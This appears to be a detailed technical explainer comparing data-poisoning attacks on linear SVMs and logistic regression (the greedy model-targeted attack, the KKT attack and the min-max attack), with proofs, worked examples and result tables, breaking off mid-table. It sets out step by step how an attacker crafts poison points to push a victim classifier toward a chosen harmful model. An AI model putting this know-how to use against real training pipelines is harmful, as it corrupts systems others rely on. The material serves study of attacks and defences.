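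The logarithmic bound also holds if the loss is strongly convex and the penalty merely convex. The loss must also be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its gradient has a fixed maximum length. No function can be both strongly convex and Lipschitz continuous over an unbounded space, because a strongly convex function keeps getting steeper. This is only a problem with how the condition is worded. The penalty keeps trained models within a bounded region, as the limits on attainable models showed, so the gradient of the whole objective has a finite maximum length there if the features are bounded.

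### The best model, not the last

The theorem applies only to the best of the models θ_1 to θ_T, so an individual model can still overshoot, as happens at the twelfth poison point of the one-weight example. The blog post from Suya and colleagues' research group omits this qualification and states that the induced model converges to the target.

This matters little to the attacker, who can submit the points that led to the best model and leave out the rest. If the attacker stops as soon as the gap is at most ε, the theorem bounds the number of iterations.

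The proof bounds the average gap across the models, so it also constrains models other than the best one. At most a tenth of the models can have a gap more than ten times the bound.

A short extension of the proof covers the last model as well. The curvature that limits r_i also ensures that retraining after the i-th point moves the parameters by at most G/(C_R(N + i)). A large gap in round i would therefore remain fairly large for a number of further rounds roughly proportional to N + i. For large i, the gaps in those rounds alone would add up to more than the logarithmic budget. So the last model's gap must also go to zero, even if the attack never stops overshooting the target. This argument gives only the slower order √(log T / T).

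### What a small loss gap means for the parameters

A small maximum loss gap doesn't immediately imply that the current and target models have similar parameters, or that the target's loss is close to or below the current model's at every point.

Suya and colleagues prove both for the hinge loss. If θ is ε-close to θ_p and the absolute weights of each model add up to at most r, then the absolute differences between their weights add up to at most r · ε.

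The proof constructs a single point with label −1, whose features are 1/r where θ has the larger weight and −1/r elsewhere. Both models' weighted sums at this point lie between −1 and 1, so neither hinge loss has reached its flat part. The gap between the two losses is therefore exactly the sum of the absolute weight differences divided by r, and it can't exceed ε.

That point has to be an allowed input. If pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, it can't have negative features, but two points can replace it. One has the label −1 and positive features only where θ has the larger weight, and the other has the label +1 and positive features only where θ_p does. Each captures part of the difference, so the limit becomes 2r · ε, provided r is at least 1 so that 1/r is an allowed pixel value.

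Conversely, if no feature exceeds q in absolute value, two models whose absolute weight differences add up to s have losses that differ by at most q · s on any point. Together, the two results imply that if θ is ε-close to θ_p, then θ_p is (r · q · ε)-close to θ. In the earlier two-feature example, the gap from the current model to the target was about 1.83, and the gap in the other direction was 3.5. With r = 3.5 and q = 1, the theorem allows the second gap to be as large as about 6.4.

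These constants can be large. For an SVM with d features, r can be as high as √(d/C_R), which is 280 for images with 784 pixels and C_R = 0.01. A maximum loss gap of 0.1 then guarantees only that the absolute weight differences add up to at most 28, or 56 if pixel values are between 0 and 1. Suya and colleagues note that models used in practice usually have smaller weights, so the real limit should be tighter.

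### Shortcuts and the guarantee

For logistic regression, Suya and colleagues rely on the search always finding a point whose loss gap is at least a fixed fraction *a* of the maximum.

With the published condition on the target, the derivation requires more than a positive fraction. The penalty difference can cancel up to m_i/(1 + δ), so what survives is at least

[a − 1/(1 + δ)] · m_i.

This is positive only if a is greater than 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 19, a search that finds 6% of the maximum is enough. With δ = 0.1, the search must find more than 91% of it. Below that threshold, adding the point may favour the current model over the target, because the loss gap is too small to outweigh the target's larger penalty. An imperfect search is therefore riskiest for targets near the edge of what the victim's training can produce.

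The attacker can also add k copies of each chosen point before retraining. The same proof works, but the model can move further at each step, and the logarithmic term in the bound becomes k times as large. The starting deficit doesn't change, so a small k loosens the bound only slightly when the clean set is large.

Suya and colleagues also suggest replacing full retraining with online gradient descent, which takes one small step per round and has regret of the same order. This saves computation, but the regret bound would then apply to the models that gradient descent passes through, while the victim still trains to the minimum. The attacker would need a separate argument, or a final check by full retraining, to know that the victim's model is close to the target.

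### The bound in numbers

All the constants are known for the one-weight example. The target −0.5 can be reached until the penalty weight rises to 2, which is 20 times the victim's 0.1, so δ = 19 and the factor (1 + δ)/δ is about 1.05. The gradient of the hinge loss is at most 1 in size and the penalty adds at most 0.1, so G = 1.1. The table uses the exact sum of 1/(N + i) instead of the logarithm. Since θ_1 is the clean model, T rounds cover models with up to T − 1 poison points.

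| Rounds T | Guaranteed gap of the best model | Gap actually achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.69 | 0.024 |
| 31 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.044 | 0 |

The guarantee is useless at T = 12 because the clean model already has a gap of 1.5, and the bound doesn't drop below that until T = 14.

Most of the slack comes from using an average to bound the best model's gap. Nine of the first twelve models have θ = 1 and a gap of 1.5. The average gap of all twelve is about 1.25, so no bound on the average could have come near 0.024, however tight its constants.

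On real data the regret term can be just as loose. The SVM attack on the digits 1 and 7 used 13,007 clean images and 6,192 poison points. An image with all 784 pixels at 1 gives the hinge loss a gradient of length 28. With that value for G and C_R = 0.01, the setting of Koh and colleagues, the logarithmic term alone keeps the upper bound on the gap above 2.4, although the attack had already reached a gap of 0.1. The theorem guarantees that the attack eventually works, but its constants are too pessimistic to predict how many points an attacker needs.

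## How do the KKT and min-max attacks approach the same problem?

An attacker using the greedy attack has to run it to learn how many poison points a target model requires. In the KKT attack of Koh and colleagues, the attacker chooses the number first, then solves for all the points together. In the min-max attack of Steinhardt and colleagues, the attacker picks points one at a time, as in the greedy attack, but aims for high loss and needs no target model.

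### The KKT attack: cancelling the clean gradient

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions state what must hold at the solution of an optimization problem. For the victim's training they reduce to one equation, because a strongly convex function has its minimum at the only point where its gradient is zero. With the usual penalty R(θ) = ½‖θ‖², a set of n poison points makes the victim learn θ_p exactly when

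G_c + G_p + (N + n) · C_R · θ_p = 0.

Here G_c is the sum of the loss gradients on the clean examples and G_p is the sum on the poison points, both computed at θ_p.

Once n is fixed, the attacker can compute G_c and the penalty term, since neither depends on where the poison points lie. The attacker then needs n allowed points whose gradients cancel a known vector.

There may be no n points that cancel the vector exactly, so Koh and colleagues minimize the squared length of the left-hand side. If a gradient of length s remains, strong convexity guarantees that the victim's model lies within s/((N + n) · C_R) of the target. This bound is weak when the penalty C_R is small. With C_R = 0.01, a leftover gradient of 0.1 per training example gives a bound of 10, while no attainable SVM in that setting has a parameter vector longer than about 14.

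Koh and colleagues' formula for SVMs includes the penalty N times instead of N + n times. The difference is small in their experiments, where the poison set is at most 3% of the size of the clean set. It would matter for Suya and colleagues' largest attack on the digit images, where the poison set is almost half the size of the clean set.

### Why two distinct points are enough

Searching for thousands of separate points would be slow, since 6,192 images of 784 pixels each would mean choosing almost five million numbers. Koh and colleagues reduce the search to two images, one per class, which the attacker then copies many times.

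For the hinge loss, a poison point with label +1 and positive loss has the gradient −x, so m such points have the same total gradient as m copies of their average. The average is an allowed point if the allowed features for each label form a convex set, as pixel values between 0 and 1 do. It also has positive loss, because its weighted sum θ_pᵀx is an average of values below 1. The same argument applies to the label −1. Points with zero loss have no gradient, so the attacker can drop them.

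With the logistic loss, each point's gradient also carries a factor between 0 and 1, which is larger when the model fits the point badly. The attacker then needs to average the points using these factors as weights. For example, if the target model's weight is 1, two points with positive labels at x = −1 and x = 1 have gradients of 0.731 and −0.269, which add up to 0.462. Their weighted average is x = −0.462, and about 1.63 copies of a single point there give the same total.

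Koh and colleagues prove that such a replacement never needs more copies than there were original points, for both the hinge and the logistic loss. As the example shows, it may need a fraction of a copy, so a real attacker has to round. The proof holds the total penalty fixed when the number of points changes. The theorem only converts one successful attack into another. If no set of n points reaches the target, two repeated points won't either.

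The result requires two classes and a margin loss, meaning one that depends on the example only through yθᵀx. For a k-class SVM, the corresponding number is k(k − 1) distinct points, or 90 for the ten digits.

### Why the attacker must set the budget first

Suppose the attacker uses n₊ copies of x₊ with label +1 and n₋ copies of x₋ with label −1. For the hinge loss, the KKT equation becomes

n₊ · x₊ − n₋ · x₋ = G_c + (N + n) · C_R · θ_p.

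On the left side, the number of points determines how far each point has to lie from zero, and on the right, it determines the size of the penalty term.

In the earlier one-weight example, with ten clean examples at z = 1, C_R = 0.1 and a target of −0.5, the z values of the n poison points must add up to −10.5 − 0.05n to produce the target exactly. This is impossible with eleven points, because no z is below −1. With twelve points the sum is −11.1, so twelve copies of z = −0.925 work. The greedy attack took thirty points to hit the target exactly, although it came within 0.024 after eleven.

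With a budget of twenty, the KKT solution is twenty copies of z = −0.575. If the attacker inserts only twelve of them, the victim's model stays at 1, where it was without any attack. A KKT solution therefore works only if every point is inserted, and the attacker has to solve the problem again for every new budget.

### Convex for the hinge loss, non-convex for the logistic loss

For the hinge loss, the leftover gradient is linear in x₊ and x₋ once the attacker has fixed n₊ and n₋, so its squared length is convex. Both points must lie where the hinge loss isn't flat, which adds only linear constraints, so a standard solver finds the best pair.

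If the solver also chooses the counts, the problem in this form is no longer convex, because it multiplies two unknowns, n₊ and x₊. Koh and colleagues instead try several splits between the classes and keep the one that gives the highest test error. On the Enron spam data, they tried seven splits for each of 48 candidate targets, or 336 convex problems. Solving for the products n₊ · x₊ and n₋ · x₋ would make the problem convex again if fractional counts are allowed, but it would find the split with the smallest leftover gradient, which may not be the most damaging one.

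The logistic loss has no such linear form. With a target weight of 1 and label +1, the size of a point's gradient is x/(1 + exp(x)) for positive x. It rises to about 0.28 near x = 1.28 and then falls, because the target model already fits points further out. If the attacker needs a gradient of size 0.2, points near 0.55 and 2.4 both provide it and points between them exceed it, so the squared error has two minima even with a single feature.

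Suya and colleagues therefore used gradient search to run the KKT attack on logistic regression, where it mostly failed. The greedy attack also requires a non-convex search there, but an easier one, because its loss gap depends on x only through two numbers, θ_tᵀx and θ_pᵀx, whereas the KKT attack must match a vector of d numbers.

### The min-max attack: a game over one loss

Steinhardt and colleagues start with the goal of raising the average loss on ordinary test data, then simplify it in two steps. First, they replace the test loss with the loss on the clean set. The two are close if the test data come from the same distribution, the clean set is large, and the victim regularizes enough to prevent overfitting. Then they add the loss on the poison points. Because losses are never negative, the total is at least as large as the clean loss.

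In the version with a penalty, which Koh and colleagues use, the attacker's problem is then to

maximize over D_p the minimum over θ of (1/N) · L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p) + (1 + n/N) · C_R · R(θ).

Steinhardt and colleagues limit the length of θ instead of penalizing it, but the argument is the same.

Next, they exchange the order of the two optimizations, so that the attacker chooses the poison after seeing θ. Moving second can only help the attacker, so the new value is an upper bound on the old one. It also makes the attacker's choice easy. For a fixed θ, the best reply is to put all n points where the loss is highest. The victim then has to minimize

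U(θ) = (1/N) · L(θ; D_c) + (n/N) · max ℓ(θ; x, y) + (1 + n/N) · C_R · R(θ),

where the maximum runs over all allowed points. U is convex whenever the loss is, even if the set of allowed points is not convex or contains only whole-number features.

The attacker minimizes U step by step and collects poison points along the way:

1. Find the allowed point on which the working model has the highest loss, and add it to the poison set.
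2. Move the working model one gradient step downhill on U, as if all n poison points were at that location.

Koh and colleagues first run some extra rounds and discard the points from them, so that the working model can settle. The poison set is complete after n more rounds. Unlike the current model in the greedy attack, the working model is not the result of training on the points collected so far.

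For both SVMs and logistic regression, the point with the smallest yθᵀx has the highest loss. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the min-max attacker finds it by setting each pixel to 0 or 1 according to the sign of its weight. The greedy attacker can't use this shortcut, because subtracting the target's loss makes the objective depend on two models. The min-max attacker can also compare all the labels in each round, so the method extends to many classes without a search over splits.

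### The certificate on worst-case loss

For any θ, U(θ) is an upper bound on the regularized training loss that any n allowed poison points can force on the victim. The lowest value of U that the attacker encounters, U*, is therefore a certificate that no attack of that size can push this loss above U*.

The attacker gets a lower bound by training the victim's model on the collected poison set and measuring its loss. A regret argument shows that the two bounds are close. Each round's loss function is computed as if all n poison points were copies of the newest one. Because the attacker picked the worst point, the learner's loss in that round is exactly U(θ). Averaged over n rounds, these loss functions equal the victim's objective on the clean set plus the collected points. The best fixed model in hindsight is therefore the model the victim will learn, and the average regret is the average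 of U minus the victim's final loss. Since U* is no larger than the average of U, the gap between the bounds is at most the average regret. Steinhardt and colleagues show that, with a suitable step size, the average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

Regret here is measured relative to the victim's final model, whereas in the proof for the greedy attack it was measured for the retrained models relative to the target.

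The certificate applies to test loss only as far as the clean training loss approximates it, and it may be loose because it includes the loss on the poison points. In the one-weight example with eight poison points, the lowest value of U is 1.69, at θ = 1. No choice of eight poison points can move θ below 1, so the clean loss stays at zero, and 1.6 of the 1.69 is loss on the poison points.

For the same reason, the attack that maximizes the combined loss may not be the most harmful one. With twelve points, the lowest value of U is 2.2, at θ = 0. Eleven points at z = −1 and one at z = +1 raise the victim's combined loss to this value, with an average clean loss of 1. Twelve points at z = −1 give a lower combined loss but move the model to θ = −0.909, where the average clean loss is about 1.91.

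### Adding a target to the min-max attack

Koh and colleagues identified this weakness and used a target model to reduce it. In each round, their attacker still looks for the point with the highest loss under the working model, but considers only points whose loss under the target is at most a threshold τ, set to 0.25 in all their experiments. The target fits the chosen points well but the working model fits them badly, so they tend to push training toward the target. Since the target has a high test loss, this raises the trained model's test loss too.

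This attack uses the target only as a guide, and the resulting model may go past it. In the one-weight example, the target −0.5 has a loss of at least 0.5 on every allowed point, so τ = 0.25 would leave no points to choose from. With τ = 0.5, only z = −1 remains, and twelve such points move the model to −0.909. The certificate is also weaker, because the new U* covers only attacks whose points meet the threshold. Koh and colleagues leave open whether target models could help tighten the original certificate.

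### The selection rules side by side

The earlier two-feature example has a current model of (1, 1) and a target of (−0.5, 3). If the min-max attacker's working model is also (1, 1), the example shows how the rules for adding a single point differ.

| Rule | Chosen point z | Current model's loss | Target's loss | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max: highest loss | (−1, −1) | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
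| Min-max with τ = 0.25 | (−1, 1/12) | 1.92 | 0.25 | 1.67 |
| Greedy: largest loss gap | (−1, 1/6) | 1.83 | 0 | 1.83 |

Capping the target's loss selects nearly the same point here as subtracting it. The rules differ once the current model reaches the target, because the loss gap is then zero everywhere and the greedy attacker stops. The capped rule still selects a point with positive loss if there is one, and adding that point can move the model away from the target. The KKT attack has no row in the table because its points depend on the clean set and the target, not on any current model.

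The three attacks also differ in what they require and what they guarantee:

| | Greedy attack | KKT attack | Min-max attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a target model | Yes | Yes | Only in the improved version |
| Needs a preset budget | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training during the search | Full retraining each round | None | One gradient step each round |
| Admissible losses | Convex, with a strongly convex penalty | Binary margin losses; a convex search only for the hinge loss | Convex |
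| Possible aims | Any that a target can express | Any that a target can express | Higher overall test loss |
| Guarantee | The best model approaches a suitable target as points are added | None that the model approaches the target | A limit on the training loss that any attack of the same size can cause |

Suya and colleagues describe the KKT attack as limited to margin losses. The zero-gradient equation holds for any differentiable convex loss, so the limit comes from the two-point theorem. Without that theorem, the attacker would have to search for many more distinct points.

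The min-max attack needs a preset budget because the poison points have a total weight of n/N in U. In the one-weight example, U is lowest at θ = 1 with eight poison points and at θ = 0 with twelve, so the attacker's target model changes with the budget. The KKT attack has to be solved again for each budget, and the computation this takes also limits how closely anyone can track the attack's progress. Suya and colleagues ran it at only five budgets per target.

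## Does it reach the target better than the KKT attack?

Suya and colleagues compared the greedy attack with the KKT attack using the same target models and the same numbers of poison points for both. The greedy attack came closer to the target in every setting for which they plotted the distance. It also did much more damage than the KKT attack to logistic regression models, but about the same damage to SVMs trained on images.

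### The experiments

The victims were linear SVMs and logistic regression models trained on Adult, Dogfish and MNIST 1–7 (the images of the digits 1 and 7).

| | Adult | MNIST 1–7 | Dogfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 15,682 | 13,007 | 1,800 |
| Test examples | 7,692 | 2,163 | 600 |
| Features | 57 | 784 | 2,048 |
| Clean SVM's test accuracy | 78.5% | 98.9% | 98.5% |
| Clean logistic model's test accuracy | 79.9% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
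| Stopping threshold ε, SVM | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Stopping threshold ε, logistic | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

For the attacks on Adult, Suya and colleagues targeted subpopulations. They removed examples to balance the two income classes, then divided the data into 20 clusters of similar people and treated the low-income members of each cluster as a possible victim group. They kept the three groups that the clean model classified most accurately, all at 100%, and called them Clusters 0, 1 and 2. Each target model classified every member of its group as high-income. Suya and colleagues concede that these groups are rather arbitrary, since a real attacker would more likely choose people by demographic traits.

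On the image datasets, the aim was to raise the overall error rate. The targets had nominal test errors of 5%, 10% and 15% on MNIST 1–7 and 10%, 20% and 30% on Dogfish. With two types of victim, there are 18 settings in all, each with one target. All the targets came from the heuristic that Koh and colleagues designed for their own attacks, so the choice of targets doesn't obviously favour the greedy attack.

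In each setting, the greedy attack ran first, until its model was ε-close to the target. The number of poison points it used, n_p, became the full budget. The KKT attack then ran five times, with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of n_p. The greedy results at those five sizes came from a single run.

Suya and colleagues left out Mei and Zhu's older model-targeted attack because it had no public code and had reportedly done worse than the KKT attack.

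### Distance to the target

Suya and colleagues measured closeness to the target model by the maximum loss gap and by the Euclidean distance between parameter vectors. For the SVM and Cluster 0, the greedy attack's values on both measures at the full budget were less than 2% of the KKT attack's. The greedy attack stopped once its loss gap fell to 0.01, so the KKT attack's gap must have been roughly 0.5 or more.

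The Euclidean distance is more informative than the loss gap, because neither attack minimizes the distance directly. The greedy attack stops only when its loss gap is small, so a small gap at n_p is guaranteed.

The preprint's appendix plots the same two measures for the 10% targets on the image data. Against SVMs, the KKT attack failed to converge reliably on MNIST 1–7 and converged more slowly than the greedy attack on Dogfish. Against logistic regression, it was unreliable on all three datasets. Suya and colleagues report a similar pattern elsewhere, but they plot only six of the 18 settings and leave out the 15% target for the SVM on MNIST 1–7, where the KKT attack did more damage.

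A model can be far from the target and still make nearly the same predictions. Doubling every weight of a linear classifier changes its losses and its distance from any target but not its predictions. This helps explain how both attacks could bring the MNIST 1–7 SVM to the same 90.2% accuracy with the 10% target, even though only the greedy attack had converged steadily.

### Damage at the full budget

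The next table shows test accuracy in percent after each attack had used all n_p points. Accuracy is for the targeted group on Adult and overall on the image data. Lower accuracy means more damage.

| Victim and data | Target | n_p | Target's accuracy | KKT | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, Adult | Cluster 0 | 1,866 | 0 | 15.4 | 0.5 |
| | Cluster 1 | 2,097 | 0 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| | Cluster 2 | 2,163 | 0 | 20.3 | 0.3 |
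| SVM, MNIST 1–7 | 5% error | 1,737 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 94.6 |
| | 10% error | 5,458 | 88.8 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| | 15% error | 6,192 | 83.3 | 82.7 | 85.9 |
| SVM, Dogfish | 10% error | 32 | 89.3 | 90.3 | 89.8 |
| | 20% error | 89 | 78.3 | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| | 30% error | 169 | 67.2 | 71.8 | 71.7 |
| Logistic, Adult | Cluster 0 | 2,005 | 0 | 24.3 | 0.4 |
| | Cluster 1 | 1,630 | 0 | 95.8 | 0.5 |
| | Cluster 2 | 2,428 | 0 | 60.2 | 0.6 |
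| Logistic, MNIST 1–7 | 5% error | 756 | 94.7 | 96.9 | 95.2 |
| | 10% error | 2,113 | 89.0 | 96.4 | 90.4 |
| | 15% error | 3,907 | 84.5 | 97.1 | 87.1 |
| Logistic, Dogfish | 10% error | 62 | 89.0 | 98.8 | 89.0 |
| | 20% error | 120 | 79.5 | 99.5 | 80.7 |
| | 30% error | 181 | 67.3 | 99.5 | 72.5 |

Against logistic regression, the greedy attack did more damage than the KKT attack in all 45 comparisons (nine targets at five budgets). The widest gap at the full budget was on Cluster 1, where accuracy was 0.5% after the greedy attack and 95.8% after the KKT attack.

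Against SVMs, the greedy attack did more damage in 30 of the 45 comparisons, the KKT attack in 11, and they tied in four. Most of the differences on image data are tiny. On Dogfish, the greedy attack led at the full budget by three, two and one of the 600 test images.

The largest difference on SVM image data at the full budget favours the KKT attack. With the 15% target on MNIST 1–7, the KKT attack reduced accuracy to 82.7% and the greedy attack reduced it to 85.9%, a difference of about 69 test images. This is partly because the greedy attack's stopping rule ended it at a loss gap of 0.1, when accuracy was still 2.6 percentage points above the target's 83.3%. The KKT attack ended slightly below the target's accuracy. The published abstract's claim that the greedy attack "either exceeds or matches" the best earlier attacks is a fair summary of the whole table but too generous for this target.

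### Damage at smaller budgets

The KKT attack's results against SVMs were erratic as the budget grew. Each cell below gives the accuracy after the KKT attack, then after the greedy attack.

| Share of n_p | Cluster 0 | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | MNIST 1–7, 15% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.8 / 98.4 | 72.2 / 77.1 | 94.9 / 24.3 | 98.3 / 97.8 |
| 40% | 65.4 / 51.6 | 41.0 / 23.6 | 15.9 / 20.3 | 96.3 / 98.1 |
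| 60% | 14.9 / 35.6 | 2.8 / 0.7 | 34.3 / 12.1 | 97.2 / 97.3 |
| 80% | 1.1 / 2.7 | 1.4 / 0.7 | 21.6 / 0.3 | 98.3 / 92.7 |
| 100% | 15.4 / 0.5 | 6.9 / 0.0 | 20.3 / 0.3 | 82.7 / 85.9 |

On Cluster 0, the KKT attack was well ahead at 60% of the budget and slightly ahead at 80%. It then got worse with another 373 points to use.

An attacker with full knowledge of the training procedure can try all five KKT solutions privately and submit the most damaging one, even if it doesn't use the whole budget. On Cluster 0, the best KKT solution uses 80% of the budget and leaves 1.1% accuracy, so the greedy attack's advantage shrinks from 14.9 percentage points to 0.6. On Cluster 1 it shrinks from 6.9 points to 1.4. On Cluster 2 the best KKT solution still leaves 15.9% accuracy, against 0.3% for the greedy attack. Choosing among the solutions changes nothing for logistic regression on Adult, because the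 KKT attack did best there at the full budget, although on Cluster 1 it had already reached 95.8% with 80% of the budget.

### Did the KKT attack have too few points?

Suya and colleagues believe the KKT attack converges poorly because it is designed to reproduce the target exactly, often with far fewer points than an exact match requires. The greedy attack uses each point only to move the model closer to the target, so it can get close even with too few points for an exact match.

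The way the SVM targets were made allows a rough check of whether the KKT attack's main problem was a shortage of points. According to the preprint, the researchers trained the three targets on MNIST 1–7 by adding 6,510, 8,648 and 10,825 examples with flipped labels. By the two-point theorem of Koh and colleagues, an exact KKT solution exists at budgets of that size, apart from rounding. The budgets in the comparison were 27%, 63% and 57% as large, so if a shortage were the main problem, the KKT attack should have done worst on the 5% target. Instead it reached 94.3% accuracy there, against the target's 94.0%, and came closer than the greedy attack did. The check is only partial because it uses accuracy instead of distance, and because an exact solution may need fewer points than were added to make the targets.

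The KKT attack did worse on Clusters 0 and 1 when its budget rose from 80% to 100% of n_p, which a shortage of points also doesn't explain.

The greedy attack's n_p points exactly produce a model that is ε-close to the target. By the two-point theorem, if the allowed features form a convex set, copies of just two points, at most n_p in total, can produce the same model, apart from rounding. A two-point attack with the full budget could therefore have come as close to the target as the greedy attack did. The KKT attack must have missed that solution for some reason other than the size of its budget.

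One possible reason is that when the KKT attack can't fully cancel the gradient at the target, it makes the leftover gradient as short as possible, regardless of direction. But a leftover gradient of a given length moves the victim's model further in directions where the training objective is flatter. Suppose that near the target the objective has a curvature of 10 along one weight and 0.1 along another. A leftover gradient of 1 along the first weight moves the model by 0.1, while a leftover of 0.5 along the second moves it by 5. Between these two, the KKT attack would select the shorter leftover and end up 50 times further from the target. The greedy attack retrains the model after adding each point, so it accounts for how far the model has actually moved.

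The Adult data may also have suited the KKT attack badly because most of the features cannot be meaningfully averaged. The preprint notes that 53 of the 57 features are binary and subject to further constraints. They encode categories such as marital status, so the average of a divorced person and a never-married person is not a valid record. If the attacks had to respect these constraints, the allowed features did not form a convex set, and two repeated points could not always replace thousands of different ones. Pixel values can be averaged freely, so this would fit the SVM results, where the KKT attack fell clearly behind on Adult but not on the images.

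The penalty term could also have contributed. As the previous section explained, the SVM formula of Koh and colleagues counts the penalty N times instead of N + n times. If Suya and colleagues used that formula unchanged, even a perfect solution would leave a gradient of n · C_R · θ_p. The distance between the victim's model and the target could then be up to n/(N + n) times the target's length. This fraction is about 3% at the largest budgets that Koh and colleagues used, 11% for Cluster 0 and 32% for the 15% target on MNIST 1–7. The leftover gradient pulls the weights toward zero, and shrinking all of them in proportion doesn't change any predictions. This error could therefore make the KKT attack look worse on distance than on damage, as it did on MNIST 1–7. The published code would show whether Suya and colleagues used the formula unchanged.

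### Did the search fail on logistic regression?

For logistic regression, Suya and colleagues blame the KKT attack's non-convex objective. The results support this explanation much better than the one for SVMs.

A search that gets stuck should gain little from a larger budget. On MNIST 1–7 with the 15% target, accuracy under the KKT attack stayed between 96.9% and 97.1% at all five budgets, although the number of poison points rose from about 780 to 3,907. On Dogfish with the 30% target, accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5% as the attacker added poison, ending above the clean model's 98.5%. Against SVMs, where the search is convex, the KKT attack lowered accuracy to 82.7% on MNIST 1–7 and 71.8% on Dogfish with the corresponding targets.

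The two-point theorem also covers the logistic loss. The greedy attack's results on the image data therefore show that two points could have produced the target model, or at least one near it, within the budget, but the KKT attack didn't find them.

However, this doesn't show how hard the search would be to fix. More random restarts might have helped, or a starting point built from the greedy attack's solution. The results also varied by cluster. On Adult, the KKT attack reduced accuracy to 24.3% on Cluster 0 and 60.2% on Cluster 2, but hardly affected Cluster 1.

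In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu and colleagues also try to cancel the gradient, but they adjust every poison point separately instead of using two repeated points. Their method, Gradient Canceling, takes gradient steps that shrink the leftover gradient and moves any point that leaves the allowed domain back into it. The poor logistic results are therefore evidence against one implementation of the KKT attack, not against every attack that works from the optimality conditions.

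### Was the comparison fair?

The greedy attack's stopping rule set the budget, n_p, so at that size the attack had succeeded by its own standard, which could have favored it in the comparison. Results at the smaller budgets suggest that this didn't matter much for damage to SVMs. Out of nine targets, the greedy attack was ahead on five at 20% of n_p, seven at 40%, and six at each of the three larger budgets.

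The design still suits the greedy attack better than the KKT attack. As *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) notes, the greedy attacker runs until the model meets a stopping criterion. A KKT attacker could pursue the same goal by searching for the smallest budget that achieves it, but five widely spaced budgets can't show what that budget is. On Cluster 0 with the SVM, about 746 points left 65.4% accuracy under the KKT attack and 51.6% under the greedy attack, while about 1,120 points left 14.9% and 35.6%. These figures don't show, for example, which attack needed fewer points to bring accuracy down to 40%.

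Most of the full budgets were also well above the 3% limit that Koh and colleagues used. Against SVMs, these budgets ranged from 1.8% of the clean set on Dogfish to 48% on MNIST 1–7. Koh and colleagues also concentrated their poison in a few places, partly to evade anomaly detectors. This comparison includes no defences, so it doesn't test how well that works.

Using one target per setting is a more serious weakness. Koh and colleagues ran their attack on many candidate targets and kept the one that led to the most damage, because a target that looks good may be hard to reach. Both attacks faced the same target here, so the design favored neither, but a different target could change which attack performs better wherever the results are close.

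The reported error margins don't settle this question. Each result is an average over four runs, and in most cases all four runs misclassified the same number of test examples. The margins therefore show how much the result varies when the same computation is repeated, but not how much it would vary with another target or another sample of clean data.

The reported budgets aren't fully consistent either. In the main results, the greedy attack needed 1,737, 5,458 and 6,192 points to come 0.1-close to the three SVM targets on MNIST 1–7. A table in the preprint's appendix gives 2,170, 5,810 and 6,762, which are 25%, 6% and 9% higher, for targets and a threshold described as the same. If the larger numbers are right, the KKT attack should have had larger budgets too, although its erratic results make it hard to predict whether that would have helped. The captions of the main result tables also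 give the SVM thresholds for logistic regression, while the text and the appendix plots give different ones.

These details could not plausibly reverse the logistic regression results, where the gaps are often tens of percentage points, but they could matter for the SVM results on images, which are much closer.

### A larger comparison in 2023

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, ran both attacks against linear SVMs on many more subpopulations. They looked for the smallest poison set that made the victim misclassify at least half of a subpopulation. This measures damage instead of closeness to a target, and it doesn't rely on a single target.

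For each group, they generated target models that misclassified between 50% and 100% of its members, in steps of five percentage points. They then ran three phases:

1. The greedy attack ran against each of these targets until the victim's model misclassified half the group.
2. The greedy attack ran again, with the models produced in phase 1 as its new targets.
3. The KKT attack ran against both sets of targets, at five budgets for each.

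The table shows how often each phase produced the smallest successful poison set.

| Data | Greedy, phase 1 | Greedy, phase 2 | KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, two features | 8,581 | 3,736 | 0 |
| Adult | 2,733 | 3 | 0 |

The KKT attack never beat the greedy attack in more than 15,000 cases, but Rose and colleagues ran it only with fewer points than the greedy attack had used against the same target, which ruled out a tie. They didn't run it with the same number of points because they already had a successful attack of that size. With the same number of points and a phase 1 model as its target, an ideal KKT search could in theory have reproduced the greedy attack's result whenever the allowed features form a convex set.

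The range of KKT budgets also started at a proven minimum for the number of points any attack needs to produce the target exactly. In most cases this minimum was close to the number the greedy attack had used, which left the KKT attack little room to improve. An attacker who only needs to mislead half the group doesn't have to produce the target exactly, so a smaller budget might have been enough. In the 2021 experiments on Cluster 0, the KKT attack reduced accuracy to 1.1% with 1,493 points, although the minimum for producing the greedy attack's final model exactly was 1,667.

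The 2023 results therefore show that the KKT attack rarely, if ever, beats the greedy attack within this narrow range of budgets. They don't show how the two compare at equal or much smaller budgets, or for logistic regression. Suya and Evans worked on both the 2021 and 2023 comparisons. The evaluation code for the 2021 experiments is public, so another group could use it to rerun the KKT attack with more targets, a finer range of budgets and a stronger search for the logistic loss.

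## Does it do more damage than attacks that maximize test error directly?

An attacker who only wants a high error rate can use an objective-driven attack, which needs no target model. In the appendix to their preprint, Suya and colleagues compare the greedy attack with four such attacks on images of the digits 1 and 7. The greedy attack did the most damage at every budget they tried, but it had a specially prepared target. Against SVMs, its lead over the min-max attack seems to come mostly from that target.

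### The comparison on digit images

The table shows the victim's test accuracy in percent. The poison percentages are relative to the 13,007 clean images, or about 650, 1,951 and 3,902 poisoning points. Without poison, the SVM's accuracy is 98.9% and the logistic model's is 99.1%.

| Victim | Attack | 5% poison | 15% poison | 30% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Greedy | 96.2 | 88.6 | 84.3 |
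| SVM | Min-max | 97.0 | 93.9 | 92.9 |
| SVM | Gradient attack of Koh and Liang | 98.7 | 98.0 | 97.2 |
| SVM | Gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues | 98.7 | 98.2 | 96.8 |
| Logistic | Greedy | 96.5 | 89.1 | 83.1 |
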